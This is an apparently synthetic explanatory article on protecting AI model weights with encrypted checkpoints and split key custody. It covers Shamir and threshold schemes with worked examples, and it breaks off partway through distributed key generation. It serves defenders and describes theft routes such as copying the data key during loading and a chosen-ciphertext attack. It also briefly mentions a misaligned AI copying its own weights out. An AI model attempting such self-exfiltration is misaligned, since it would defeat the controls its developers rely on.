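# Splitting control of the keys that decrypt AI model weights

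## What an encrypted checkpoint protects, and where control of its key can be split

The weights of an AI model are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, and they determine most of what the model can do. Developers save them in files called checkpoints, often together with the optimizer state, which is extra data that a training run needs to resume. Anyone who copies a checkpoint and has the computers to run it can use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. Developers can encrypt their checkpoints so that they have to guard a small key instead of a very large file. One way to guard the key is split key custody, in which the developer divides control of it among several people, devices or organisations so that a single theft, bribe or mistake is not enough to decrypt the model.

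Payment networks, the operators of the DNS root (the top of the internet's naming system), certificate authorities (which vouch for the identity of websites) and cryptocurrency custodians have split control of keys for years. Most knowledge of how such schemes work and fail comes from their experience. For model weights, there is more guidance than experience. Much of this guidance builds on a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024.

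### From storage to GPU memory

Take a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each. Its checkpoint fills two terabytes before any optimizer state. To protect it, the training software generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the file with a symmetric cipher, meaning one in which the same key locks and unlocks. Such ciphers are fast enough for terabytes. The software then has to put the data key somewhere, and leaving it next to the checkpoint would defeat the exercise. So a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key, and the software stores the result beside the encrypted file. This is envelope encryption. Write W for the weights, D for the data key and K for the wrapping key, and let Enc(key, message) stand for encryption. The storage system then holds two items:

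Enc(D, W) and Enc(K, D)

A thief who copies the whole storage system gets both and can read neither without K.

K usually lives in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, or in a key management service, which does the same job for many applications and may keep its own top-level keys in HSMs. Only the 32 bytes of D pass through the HSM, so a slow device or a committee of people can control access to a checkpoint of several terabytes, and one wrapping key can cover hundreds of checkpoints that each have their own data key. K can also be a key pair, with a public half that encrypts and a private half that decrypts. The training cluster can then wrap new data keys on its own with the public half, and only opening a checkpoint requires the private half.

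To load the model, the machine that will serve it fetches the encrypted checkpoint and the encrypted key, Enc(K, D), and sends Enc(K, D) to the HSM with its credentials. The HSM checks the credentials against its access policy, unwraps D internally and returns it over an encrypted connection. D is then in the memory of a computer that is far less well defended than the HSM. The computer decrypts the checkpoint piece by piece in main memory and copies the weights to its GPUs. Without special hardware, the weights pass through main memory and stay in GPU memory as plaintext. An intruder with administrator rights can try to copy the weights from either place, or try to copy D. Anyone who saves D during loading can later decrypt every stored copy of that checkpoint without contacting the HSM again.

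Engineers classify these protections by the state of the data. Encryption at rest covers stored files, encryption in transit covers data crossing a network, and encryption in use covers data in memory while a processor works on it. Full-disk encryption counts as encryption at rest. It protects the data if someone steals the drive, but a running server automatically decrypts the disk for any program with permission to read the file, so an intruder logged in to that server can copy the plaintext. Encrypting the checkpoint under its own data key, D, protects it from that intruder as long as they cannot get D.

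Encryption in use depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Even in a TEE, the chip computes on plaintext. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around the compute cores because sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation". It also notes that the isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on a TEE in the host's CPU, and that commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

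### What splitting the key leaves exposed

Splitting control of K only restricts the unwrapping of D. It protects checkpoints in storage, in backups and on drives being shipped, and it determines who can decrypt them and when. It does not protect weights already decrypted on a running machine. A popular model's weights may stay in plaintext in GPU memory continuously for months, and a thief who breaks into one of those machines doesn't need any share of K to steal them.

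Several other thefts in RAND's catalogue also bypass the key. In model extraction and distillation, the attacker uses the model's answers rather than a checkpoint. RAND also lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and an unencrypted checkpoint forgotten in a researcher's directory would be one example. Splitting K among five executives gives a developer little protection if such a copy remains.

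No form of key splitting protects weights after they are decrypted, so other controls have to cover the running machine. Thiergart and colleagues would confine decrypted weights to isolated "Weight Enclaves" and physically cap the rate at which data can leave them. At an illustrative cap of one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, or less if the thief first compressed them to lower precision. The draft leaves the actual limit to each developer, and the method works only where the model is much larger than the outputs that must legitimately leave the enclave.

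### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "split key" and "multi-party control" for three different designs. In all three, a set number of people, such as three of five, must take part before a checkpoint opens. The designs differ in where the whole wrapping key exists, and so in who could bypass that requirement alone.

**Shares reassembled for use.** Software splits K into shares and gives one to each holder. When the developer needs K, enough holders bring their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key and unwraps D. One holder acting alone learns nothing useful. But anyone who controls the machine while it rebuilds K, such as its administrator or an attacker who planted malware earlier, can copy the whole key and open every checkpoint wrapped under it. The same is true of the machine that first generated and split K. A thief who copies K at either point no longer needs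 the holders, who may never learn of the theft.

**Threshold decryption.** Each holder also has a share of the private wrapping key here, but the whole key is never assembled during decryption. Instead, each holder's device applies its share to the wrapped data key and sends back a partial result, and enough partial results combine into D. The loading machine still receives D, so an intruder there can take that one checkpoint, but not the others. Either of two parties could still defeat the scheme alone. Whoever created the key could do so if they made it whole before distributing the shares. Distributed key generation, which creates the key already in shares, removes this weakness. The supplier of the holders' devices or software could also do so if all the holders use the same supplier, because a single backdoor would give access to every share.

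**Quorum approval.** The developer keeps K whole inside an HSM or a key management service and divides only the permission to use it. The device unwraps D once enough people have authenticated and approved. An attacker could bypass this rule by extracting K from the hardware, a manufacturer could do so by signing malicious firmware, and an administrator could do so by editing the policy or restoring a backup of K into a device with a laxer policy. If the approval step is ordinary workflow software in front of a key management service, that software's administrators could also bypass the rule, as could anyone who steals the credential it uses to call the service.

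Quorum approval is the easiest of the three to run and to change when people leave, and with a good HSM it may be the sensible choice. But its security depends on the device and its configuration, so having five approvers does not put five independent obstacles in front of someone attacking the device.

### The adversaries

With envelope encryption, an outside thief who copies stored files cannot decrypt them as long as K is kept elsewhere, whether or not control of the key is split. Splitting matters once the outsider has taken over an employee's account or computer, because if that employee can unwrap a data key alone, so can the outsider. RAND traces the breach of the password manager LastPass to a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had patched the flaw more than two years earlier.

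Split custody is meant to protect against a single insider. RAND's experts disagreed about many things, but they came to agree that insiders were a significant source of risk. Their report explains that a recruiter need not reveal whom he serves, and can pose as an ally of a cause the employee already believes in. He might ask for something small, such as copying one file, then threaten to expose the employee for having done it. With a threshold of three, he has to succeed with three key holders, and one careless holder who loses a share has not lost the key.

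A threshold is the number of holders needed to open the checkpoint, so insiders can always open it if enough of them collude. Relying on that number assumes that a thief must recruit each holder separately, but holders on the same team who share a grievance may all be persuaded by the same story. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, the US standards institute NIST suggests rotating the people who perform dual authorisation to make collusion harder. Holders can also help a thief unintentionally by approving a request that a compromised computer displays incorrectly.

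A cloud operator may run the storage, the key management service and the machine that loads the weights. If it runs all three, quorum approval among the developer's staff restrains the staff but does much less to restrain the operator. Keeping K in HSMs outside the operator's control, or spreading threshold shares across several providers, protects the stored weights from the operator, but the developer still depends on TEEs to protect them on the loading machine. The same problem arises when a customer runs the model on its own premises. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE that releases weight keys only to machines that can prove their configuration. An OPAQUE executive summed this up as protecting "the model from the customer".

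States have the powers of all the other attackers and some of their own. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion, armed break-in and military takeover, as well as access that a company's own leadership grants, often covertly. Splitting the key among employees is a weak defense when leadership cooperates, since employees tend to follow instructions. A state can also legally compel every holder in its jurisdiction at once. Placing shares in several countries makes that harder, but it does not stop a state from seizing the building where the weights are already running. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on home soil. Thiergart and colleagues plan against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on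 budgets of up to $1 billion. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, although version 0.1 of their standard has no measures specific to it.

### What official and expert guidance asks for

RAND groups its recommendations by attacker into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and all five include some form of encryption.

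| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures on encryption, keys and approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Weight encryption on a "best effort" basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | All keys in a key management system; no transport of weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multiparty authorisation for sensitive interactions with weights |
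| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | TEEs for weights in use, when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No alternative route for retrieving keys |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for split custody. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet all the SL2 encryption rules even if one administrator could unwrap every data key. Another RAND table of controls for model weights adds hardware-based encryption at rest, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include secure enclaves for data during processing. Neither measure by itself requires a second person.

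Published assessments suggest that the upper security levels have become more attainable since 2024. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that its researchers think a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", but in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) RAND researchers argue that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities now, provided they only serve models, run fixed software and have little connectivity. The SL5 Task Force judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers still falls short of SL5. The task force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI developers, chip suppliers and security specialists, also produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

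Government advice is more specific about where to keep the key. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, its civilian counterpart CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, advises organisations that run models developed by someone else to encrypt weights at rest and keep the keys in an HSM. For archived releases, it says the purpose is to prevent anyone from reaching the encrypted model and its key in the same place. It separately recommends limiting access to weights to a set of privileged users under two-person control. It leaves the deployer to combine the two measures, for example by configuring the HSM to require two approvals before unwrapping a data key.

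Thiergart and colleagues come closer to combining them. Their March 2026 draft calls for dual authorisation of privileged operations, especially those involving protected models or "cryptographic keys protecting them". It also requires at least one person from the most heavily vetted tier of staff to take part in operations on weights. Under a separate provision, each AI accelerator in a Weight Enclave should have a dedicated secure element for keys that the host computer cannot read, and should block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything. With such hardware, the plaintext weights would never pass through main memory, and an intruder on the host would find neither the weights nor D.

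The draft covers only measures with long lead times and gives little detail on key custody. It has no rules on how many holders a key should have beyond the two approvers, or on how to generate, back up or replace the key. To enforce dual authorisation, it accepts either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". A developer could therefore comply with a key that no single person can reconstruct, or with a whole key behind approval software that one administrator can reconfigure.

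## Cutting a key into shares: Shamir's scheme

Suppose a developer wants any three of five officers to be able to recover the wrapping key K, while any two together learn nothing about it. If the developer cut the 32 bytes of K into five strips, losing one strip would mean losing the key, and four officers who pooled their strips could, with enough computing power, find the missing 51 or so bits by trying every possibility. Keeping a full copy in each of five safes would protect against loss, but a thief would have to break into only one safe.

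Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved the problem with a polynomial. He started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each scientist carries one number. G. R. Blakley published a different scheme the same year, which Shamir called somewhat less efficient.

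### Making the shares and recovering the key

Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The person or program that splits the key, known as the dealer, hides the secret at the point where such a curve crosses the vertical axis, then hands out other points on the curve. For a t-of-n split of a secret s, the dealer takes these steps:

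1. Choose a prime p larger than both s and n. All the arithmetic that follows is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
2. Draw t − 1 coefficients a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ at random, each with equal probability from the numbers 0 to p − 1.
3. Form the polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹.
4. Give each holder i, from 1 to n, the share f(i), and erase everything else.

Numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, so addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work, except division by zero. Dividing by 2 modulo 17, for example, means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which equals 1 modulo 17.

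Take p = 17, a secret of 13 and a threshold of three. The dealer happens to draw the coefficients 10 and 2, so f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². The five shares are:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | 25 | 41 | 61 | 85 | 113 |
| Share (modulo 17) | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 11 |

Holder 4's share of zero is as useful as any other.

To recover the secret, three holders need the value of the polynomial at x = 0. Lagrange interpolation gives it as a weighted sum of their shares. The weight for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other holders j who take part. If holders 1, 2 and 5 turn up, the weights are:

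- Holder 1: (2/1) × (5/4) = 5/2 = 11
- Holder 2: (1/−1) × (5/3) = −5/3 = 4
- Holder 5: (1/−4) × (2/−3) = 1/6 = 3

The sum is 11 × 8 + 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 149, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17, so the secret is 13. The weights 11, 4 and 3 depend only on who takes part, so they don't need to be secret.

Software can split a 32-byte key as one number, which requires a prime above 2²⁵⁶, or treat each byte as a separate secret in a field of 256 elements. Shamir suggested breaking long secrets into blocks. He also noted that the dealer can issue more shares from the same polynomial later, and can give important people several shares each. In his example, a company president with three shares can sign cheques alone. Giving one person enough shares to rebuild a model's wrapping key would bring back the single point of theft that the split was meant to remove.

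### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire. They know that f(1) = 8, that f(2) = 7 and that the polynomial has the form s + a₁x + a₂x². Solving the two equations gives a₁ = 4 + 7s and a₂ = 4 + 9s, so each of the 17 possible secrets fits their shares with exactly one pair of coefficients. Here are four of the 17:

| Candidate secret | Polynomial | f(1) | f(2) | f(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
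| 0 | 4x + 4x² | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 11x + 13x² | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 13 | 13 + 10x + 2x² | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 16 | 16 + 14x + 12x² | 8 | 7 | 12 |

The dealer drew each coefficient uniformly from 17 values, so every pair of coefficients had the same chance, 1 in 289. The shares 8 and 7 were therefore equally likely under every possible secret, and seeing them gives the conspirators no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Shamir's general proof is the same argument with t − 1 shares and p candidates. It holds however much computing power the conspirators have, which is why cryptographers call this perfect secrecy.

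The proof depends on modular arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2's share would be 41. Since f(2) = s + 2a₁ + 4a₂, that share is odd exactly when the secret is odd, so holder 2 alone would learn the last bit of the key. The proof also requires uniformly random coefficients, and several of the implementation errors described below come from violating that condition.

### Sharing the key instead of the weights

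A checkpoint is also a long number, so a developer could split the weights themselves, block by block, but the shares would be very large. Perfect secrecy requires every share to be at least as large as the secret. In the example, holders 1 and 2 need one more share, and each possible value of that share leads to a different secret. If there were fewer possible shares than possible secrets, some secrets would match no share, and the two holders could rule them out. Five shares of a two-terabyte checkpoint take up ten terabytes, and three holders would have to bring six terabytes together to load the model. Five shares of a 32-byte key take up 160 bytes, plus the holders' numbers.

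*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) showed how to split a large file among several holders using much less storage than applying Shamir's scheme to the whole file. The dealer encrypts the file under a fresh random key, then cuts the encrypted file into n fragments with an erasure code, which adds redundancy so that any t fragments can rebuild it. The dealer then splits the key with Shamir's scheme and gives each holder one fragment and one key share. The erasure code can use the same kind of polynomial as Shamir's scheme, but with data in all t coefficients instead of only the constant term. This shrinks each fragment to 1/t of the file's size. The polynomial no longer hides the data, but the encryption does.

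In Krawczyk's example, which has five servers and a threshold of three, his method adds 66% to the storage that the original file needs, while plain secret sharing adds 400%. For the two-terabyte checkpoint, each server would hold about 0.67 terabytes, and all five together would hold about 3.3. The secrecy is no longer perfect, because it depends on the cipher, but a developer who uses envelope encryption depends on a cipher anyway. Krawczyk was more critical of "ramp" schemes, which shorten shares by letting each one leak a little information. An attacker with fewer than t of those shares can rule out particular values of the secret.

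Dispersing the encrypted checkpoint is worthwhile if the developer wants it to survive the loss of whole storage sites, or wants to make a thief break into several sites to get even the full ciphertext. Otherwise the developer can keep it in one piece, with ordinary backups, and split only the key.

The developer must also choose which key to split. Krawczyk noted, when discussing government access to encrypted messages, that once the holders recover a split key, it unlocks every past and future message encrypted under it. Likewise, recovering K would unlock every past and future checkpoint beneath it. A developer could instead split each checkpoint's data key directly, so that a recovery would expose only that checkpoint. But the dealer would have to run for every saved checkpoint, and the holders would have hundreds of shares to look after.

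### The dealer, the recovery machine and false shares

Shamir's proof covers the shares that holders keep, but not the two machines that handle the whole key, the dealer's and the one that rebuilds it. Even if nobody attacks the dealer's machine, a copy of K may be left in its log files or backups, and anyone who finds that copy can use it without collecting any shares. This is one reason to prefer distributed key generation.

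Shamir imagined a cheque-signing device that reads three executives' magnetic cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and later destroys it. He argued that the device needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets. This is true while the device is idle, unless someone has altered it to keep the copy.

A holder can also submit a false share. If holder 5 submits 12 instead of 11, the weighted sum comes to 16 instead of 13. The other holders cannot tell that 16 is wrong until the recovered key fails to unwrap anything, and even then they do not know whose share was false. If holder 5 sees the result, he alone can recover the true secret by subtracting 3, because his extra 1 was multiplied by his weight of 3.

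Extra shares help expose a false one. Three shares always fit some parabola, but a fourth will usually miss it if one of the four is false. If all five shares are available and one is false, only one set of four fits a single parabola, and the share left out is the false one. The dealer can also sign the shares so that the recovery machine rejects altered ones. Krawczyk used signatures to protect his scheme, and suggested a less resource-intensive alternative in which the holders store fingerprints of each other's shares.

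Signatures do not help if the dealer issued a bad share, through malice or a software bug. If the dealer gave holder 5 the number 12, holders 1, 2 and 3 would recover 13, while holders 1, 2 and 5 would recover 16. A developer might not need holder 5's share until years later, after another holder has left or died, and only then discover that it can't decrypt the archived checkpoints.

### Checking a share without revealing it

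Verifiable secret sharing schemes let holders detect bad shares. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) describes one in which each holder can check a share on receipt, without exchanging further messages with the dealer. The scheme relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Given suitable public numbers g and P, anyone can raise g to the power a, modulo P. Finding a from the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer when P is large.

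The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient, C₀ = gˢ and Cⱼ = g^(aⱼ), all modulo P. Holder i then checks that

g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) × … × Cₜ₋₁^(i^(t−1)) (mod P)

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the exponent on the right is s + a₁i + a₂i² and so on, which is f(i), and the two sides match if the share is correct. The example can use P = 103 and g = 8, because the powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 30, 93 and 64. Holder 2, whose share is 7, computes 8⁷ = 72 on the left and 30 × 93² × 64⁴ = 72 on the right, and accepts the share. Holder 2 would reject a share of 6, which gives 9 on the left. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 17 exponents, so real systems use far larger primes or elliptic curves. The same check exposes a holder who brings a false share to a recovery.

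The holders must all see the same commitments, because a dishonest dealer could otherwise send each holder a separate set that matches that holder's bad share. Chen and Lindell, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (2024), have the holders send each other the commitments they received and abort if any differ. They also discuss the scheme's publication of gˢ, which many regard as a flaw. If s is an elliptic-curve private key, gˢ is the matching public key, so publishing it does no harm and lets the holders confirm that they have shares of the right key. If the secret is a symmetric key K, gᴷ has no such use, and it lets a thief test guesses at K. That is harmless for a random 256-bit key but dangerous for one derived from a weak password.

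*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) removes the leak by adding a second random polynomial r(x) and a second public base h. The dealer commits to each pair of coefficients, a from f and b from r, as g^a × h^b, and holder i receives both f(i) and r(i). The check has the same form, with g^f(i) × h^r(i) on the left. For any commitment and any candidate secret there is a value of b that fits, so the commitments reveal nothing about K, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Each share is twice as long, however, and a dealer who can compute the discrete logarithm of h to the base g can pass off inconsistent shares.

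Pedersen proved that no scheme of this one-way kind can have both perfect secrecy and shares that even an all-powerful dealer cannot fake. His choice of perfect secrecy seems better for a symmetric wrapping key, because a dealer who wants to cheat must break the discrete logarithm before sending the last share, while a thief who saves Feldman's commitments can wait decades for a quantum computer to break them. With Pedersen's commitments alone, the holders can check only that their shares agree with each other, so they still need a trial decryption to confirm that the secret is K.

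### Errors in working software

Shamir's scheme takes a few dozen lines of code, and programmers have often made mistakes implementing it. Most of the published cases involve cryptocurrency wallets, but the mathematics is the same for a wrapping key.

A holder numbered 0 would receive f(0), which is the secret. Most software avoids this by numbering holders from 1, but some uses longer identifiers and must check that none is zero. *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021), an advisory from the security firm Trail of Bits, listed six codebases that made this check in ordinary arithmetic instead of modulo the prime. In the modulo-17 example, a holder registered as number 17 would pass the check and receive f(17) = f(0) = 13. The six included a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and several copies derived from it. Five had fixed the bug by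 20 December 2021, and the sixth had not answered the firm's emails. Trail of Bits blamed a lack of documentation for programmers, since the danger of a share at zero was already well known.

Other programmers have weakened the random coefficients. Armory, a once-popular Bitcoin wallet, derived them from the data by repeated hashing. Its developer, Alan Reiner, explained that this let users print extra shares of a backup later without replacing the old ones. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Shamir Secret Snakeoil*, the hashing combined with other errors so that anyone with the first share and one other could recover the key, whatever threshold the user had chosen. Armory could test up to 50 combinations of shares to check that they all gave the same result, but such a test cannot detect this kind of flaw, because shares made with predictable coefficients still recover the key correctly.

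Reusing coefficients is just as dangerous. If a dealer splits two keys with the same coefficients, any holder can subtract one of their two shares from the other and learn the difference between the keys. If the software splits a key byte by byte and uses the same coefficients for every byte, a single holder can narrow a 32-byte key to 256 candidates.

Ledger's *Extracting seeds from Wallets* (2019) describes an equally complete failure in HTC's Exodus phone. The phone split the secret for a user's wallet among five trusted contacts, any three of whom were meant to be able to restore it. Researchers at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, found a bug that let an attacker recover the secret remotely from just one part. HTC fixed the bug.

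Restricting the polynomial's coefficients can leak information, even when the restriction is meant to improve security. Heiderich and Conde (2023), in *Audit-Report Privy.io Shamir Secret Sharing 02.2023*, reviewed the library of Privy, a wallet company, and rated it a high-severity problem that the polynomial's degree could fall below t − 1, which happens when the highest coefficient is zero. Privy says that its library excludes zero for that coefficient. But Shamir's proof counts zero among the equally likely values, and an occasional zero does no harm because an attacker cannot tell when it has occurred. If zero is excluded, holders 1 and 2 in the modulo-17 example can rule out a secret of 9, the only candidate that lies on a straight line with their shares.

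Privy maintains that an attacker would need to see thousands of splits of the same secret to exploit this, and the arithmetic supports that. Someone who sees t − 1 shares from each split can rule out one value per byte each time, and needs about 1,600 splits on average to determine a single byte. The flaw poses little risk to a developer who splits a wrapping key once, but software that splits the same key again for every backup could eventually expose it. Lopez (2026), in *Review request*, asked other cryptographers to examine a similar bias in his own backup design, which discards any polynomial whose shares are too large for its word list.

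Some errors lock the owners out instead. When several parties create a key jointly, each contributes a polynomial, and the sum of the polynomials defines the shared key. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how one participant could secretly raise the threshold in several such systems. In a three-of-five scheme, a participant who contributes a polynomial with an extra x³ term raises the threshold to four, and three honest holders then compute the wrong key. The software can prevent this by checking that each participant provides exactly three commitments, the same number as the threshold. Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard* (2024), a review of another product, found this check missing and rated the problem medium severity.

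For a wrapping key, the consequences could be worse than that rating suggests. The owners of a signing key notice a failed signature at once, but a developer may not open an archived checkpoint for years. By then, too few holders may remain to meet the raised threshold. The holders can catch the problem by decrypting a test file with exactly t shares before the developer wraps any real data key under K.

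## Decrypting without ever reassembling the key

Threshold decryption avoids the need for a machine that reassembles the key, as in Shamir's scheme, because the holders' devices send partial results instead of their shares. Most designs adapt ElGamal encryption, a public-key method from the 1980s. Decrypting an ElGamal ciphertext takes one exponentiation with the private key, and the holders' devices can each do part of that calculation.

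### Threshold ElGamal in small numbers

ElGamal relies on the discrete logarithm problem, like Feldman's commitments. The private wrapping key is a number s, and the public key is h = gˢ. To wrap a data key D, the training cluster draws a fresh random number r, stores two values and erases r:

c = gʳ and d = D ⊕ H(hʳ)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a random-looking string of bits. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which here flips the bits of D wherever H(hʳ) has a 1. This masks D, and applying the same mask again restores it. Anyone who knows s can compute the mask without r, because cˢ and hʳ both equal g^(rs).

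The example works modulo 23 with g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponent arithmetic is modulo 11. Let s = 7, so h = 2⁷ = 13. A dealer shares s among three holders with the polynomial 7 + 3x, and any two of them can decrypt. The cluster draws r = 4, stores c = 2⁴ = 16, and masks D with the hash of 13⁴ = 18.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sᵢ | 10 | 2 | 5 |
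| Public check value g^(sᵢ) | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Partial result c^(sᵢ) | 13 | 3 | 6 |

To load the checkpoint, a machine sends c = 16 to holders 1 and 3, who return 13 and 6. The Lagrange coefficients are the same as in Shamir's scheme, 3/(3 − 1) = 7 and 1/(1 − 3) = 5, but the machine uses them as exponents instead of multipliers:

13⁷ × 6⁵ = 9 × 2 = 18

It hashes 18 and removes the mask from D. In effect, it has raised 16 to the power 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The interpolation has produced s only in the exponent, so extracting it would require solving a discrete logarithm. Holders 1 and 2 would also have produced 18, with coefficients of 2 and 10. The value 18 unmasks only this data key, because the cluster draws a new r for every checkpoint.

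Real systems use elliptic curves, where the numbers are about 256 bits long. The holders must also encrypt their replies to the requesting machine, because an eavesdropper who has copied the stored files and intercepts enough partial results can compute D too.

The computation takes a fraction of a second. In *SplitKey*, Laud, Pankova and colleagues (2026) timed a two-party version on a 32-byte message, the size of a data key. Decryption took 117 milliseconds on the client and 39 on the server, excluding network delay. The ciphertext was 3,758 bytes. Their code is a proof of concept, but even a much slower version would add little to the time needed to load two terabytes of weights.

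### Proving that a partial result is correct

If holder 3 returned 12 instead of 6, the machine would compute the wrong mask and recover a useless D, without knowing which holder to blame. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, have each holder attach a proof to the partial result. Holder 3 must show that the exponent that turns 2 into the public check value 9 also turns 16 into 6, without revealing that this exponent is 5:

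1. Holder 3 draws a random number, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and 16³ = 2.
2. He hashes these two numbers together with his partial result to get a challenge that he can't choose. Suppose it is 4.
3. He computes 3 + 4 × 5 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11, and sends this response with the challenge.

The machine tests whether 2¹ equals 8 × 9⁴ and whether 16¹ equals 2 × 6⁴, and both are true. If the partial result were 12 and the challenge were the same, the second test would fail because its right-hand side would be 3, not 16. A false result can pass for at most one value of the challenge, so a cheat has a 1 in 11 chance here and about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance per attempt on a typical elliptic curve. The response reveals nothing about the share, because the random number from step 1 hides it.

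If a proof fails, the machine discards that result and asks another holder. The holders don't need to communicate with each other or be online at the same time, so they can work in different countries and answer hours apart. Shoup and Gennaro designed the scheme this way so it could run over ordinary, unreliable networks.

### Why holders must reject altered ciphertexts

An attacker can choose what to send to holders who answer decryption requests. Suppose a researcher has permission to open a small test checkpoint but not the company's best model. She copies the best model's c = 16 from storage. The holders would refuse a request for 16, so she multiplies it by 2, modulo 23, and submits the result, 9, as if it belonged to the test checkpoint. The holders have never seen 9 before and have no reason to refuse it. Their partial results, 18 and 8, combine into 4. She divides 4 by the public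 key 13, again modulo 23, and gets 18, which unmasks the best model's data key.

Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. Many single-key systems prevent it by decrypting internally, checking whether the ciphertext was well formed, and releasing the result only if it was. Shoup and Gennaro point out that this doesn't work when several holders decrypt, because the attacker may already have the partial results by the time anyone can check the combined one. Before using its share, each holder needs to run a test that works on the ciphertext alone.

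In Shoup and Gennaro's scheme TDH1, the cluster hashes the parts of the wrapped key to get a second base, raises it to the same r, and adds a proof that both exponents are equal, the same kind of proof that holders attach to partial results. Changing any part of the wrapped key changes the second base, which invalidates the old proof. The researcher in the example would then need the new base raised to the power r + 1, which she cannot compute because the cluster erased r. Shoup and Gennaro proved TDH1 secure under the assumptions that nobody can compute g^(xy) from gˣ and gʸ and that the hash functions are perfectly random. Their other scheme, TDH2, is more efficient but needs a stronger assumption.

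A simpler design attaches only a proof that whoever made the ciphertext knew r. Several papers had claimed that this was secure, but Shoup and Gennaro showed that the usual method of proving it can take time that doubles with every decryption request. The claims therefore lacked a valid proof, though Shoup and Gennaro did not break the design.

The proof for TDH1 assumes that the attacker chooses which holders to corrupt before the key exists, but a real thief might study the holders first and then pick the weakest. Newer schemes have proofs against such adaptive attackers. With few holders, this limitation is small. A three-of-five scheme has only ten pairs of holders to corrupt, so a standard argument based on guessing the pair in advance extends the proof to adaptive attackers and weakens the guarantee by at most a factor of ten.

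### Tying a request to a model and a purpose

The hash that produces the second base can also cover a label, readable text that the cluster attaches when it wraps the key. Changing the label on an existing wrapped key invalidates the proof. Shoup and Gennaro's main example is police access to encrypted calls, where the label contains the callers' identities and the time. The decryption service refuses any ciphertext whose label falls outside the court order.

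For a checkpoint, the label could contain the model's name, the training step, the permitted purpose and the public key of the machine that should receive D. A holder's device would show the label to the holder, compare it with the request, and encrypt its partial result to that machine's public key. If the developer wants to allow both safety testing and public serving, the cluster can wrap D twice under separate labels, and the holders can apply a stricter rule to one label.

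A label restricts only the release of D. A machine that obtains D for safety testing can then use it to serve the model or send a copy to a thief. A label also doesn't prove who wrote it, because anyone with the public key can wrap a key of their own under any label. The cluster should therefore sign the keys it wraps.

### Generating the key in shares

In the small example, a dealer knew that s = 7. Distributed key generation does without one. In a widely used protocol by Pedersen, every holder deals a random secret, and the private key is the sum of those secrets:

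1. Each holder draws a random polynomial, sends every holder one point on it, and publishes Feldman's commitments to its coefficients.
2. The holders check the points they received and complain publicly about any that fail. The group disqualifies a dealer who doesn't answer a complaint with a correct point.
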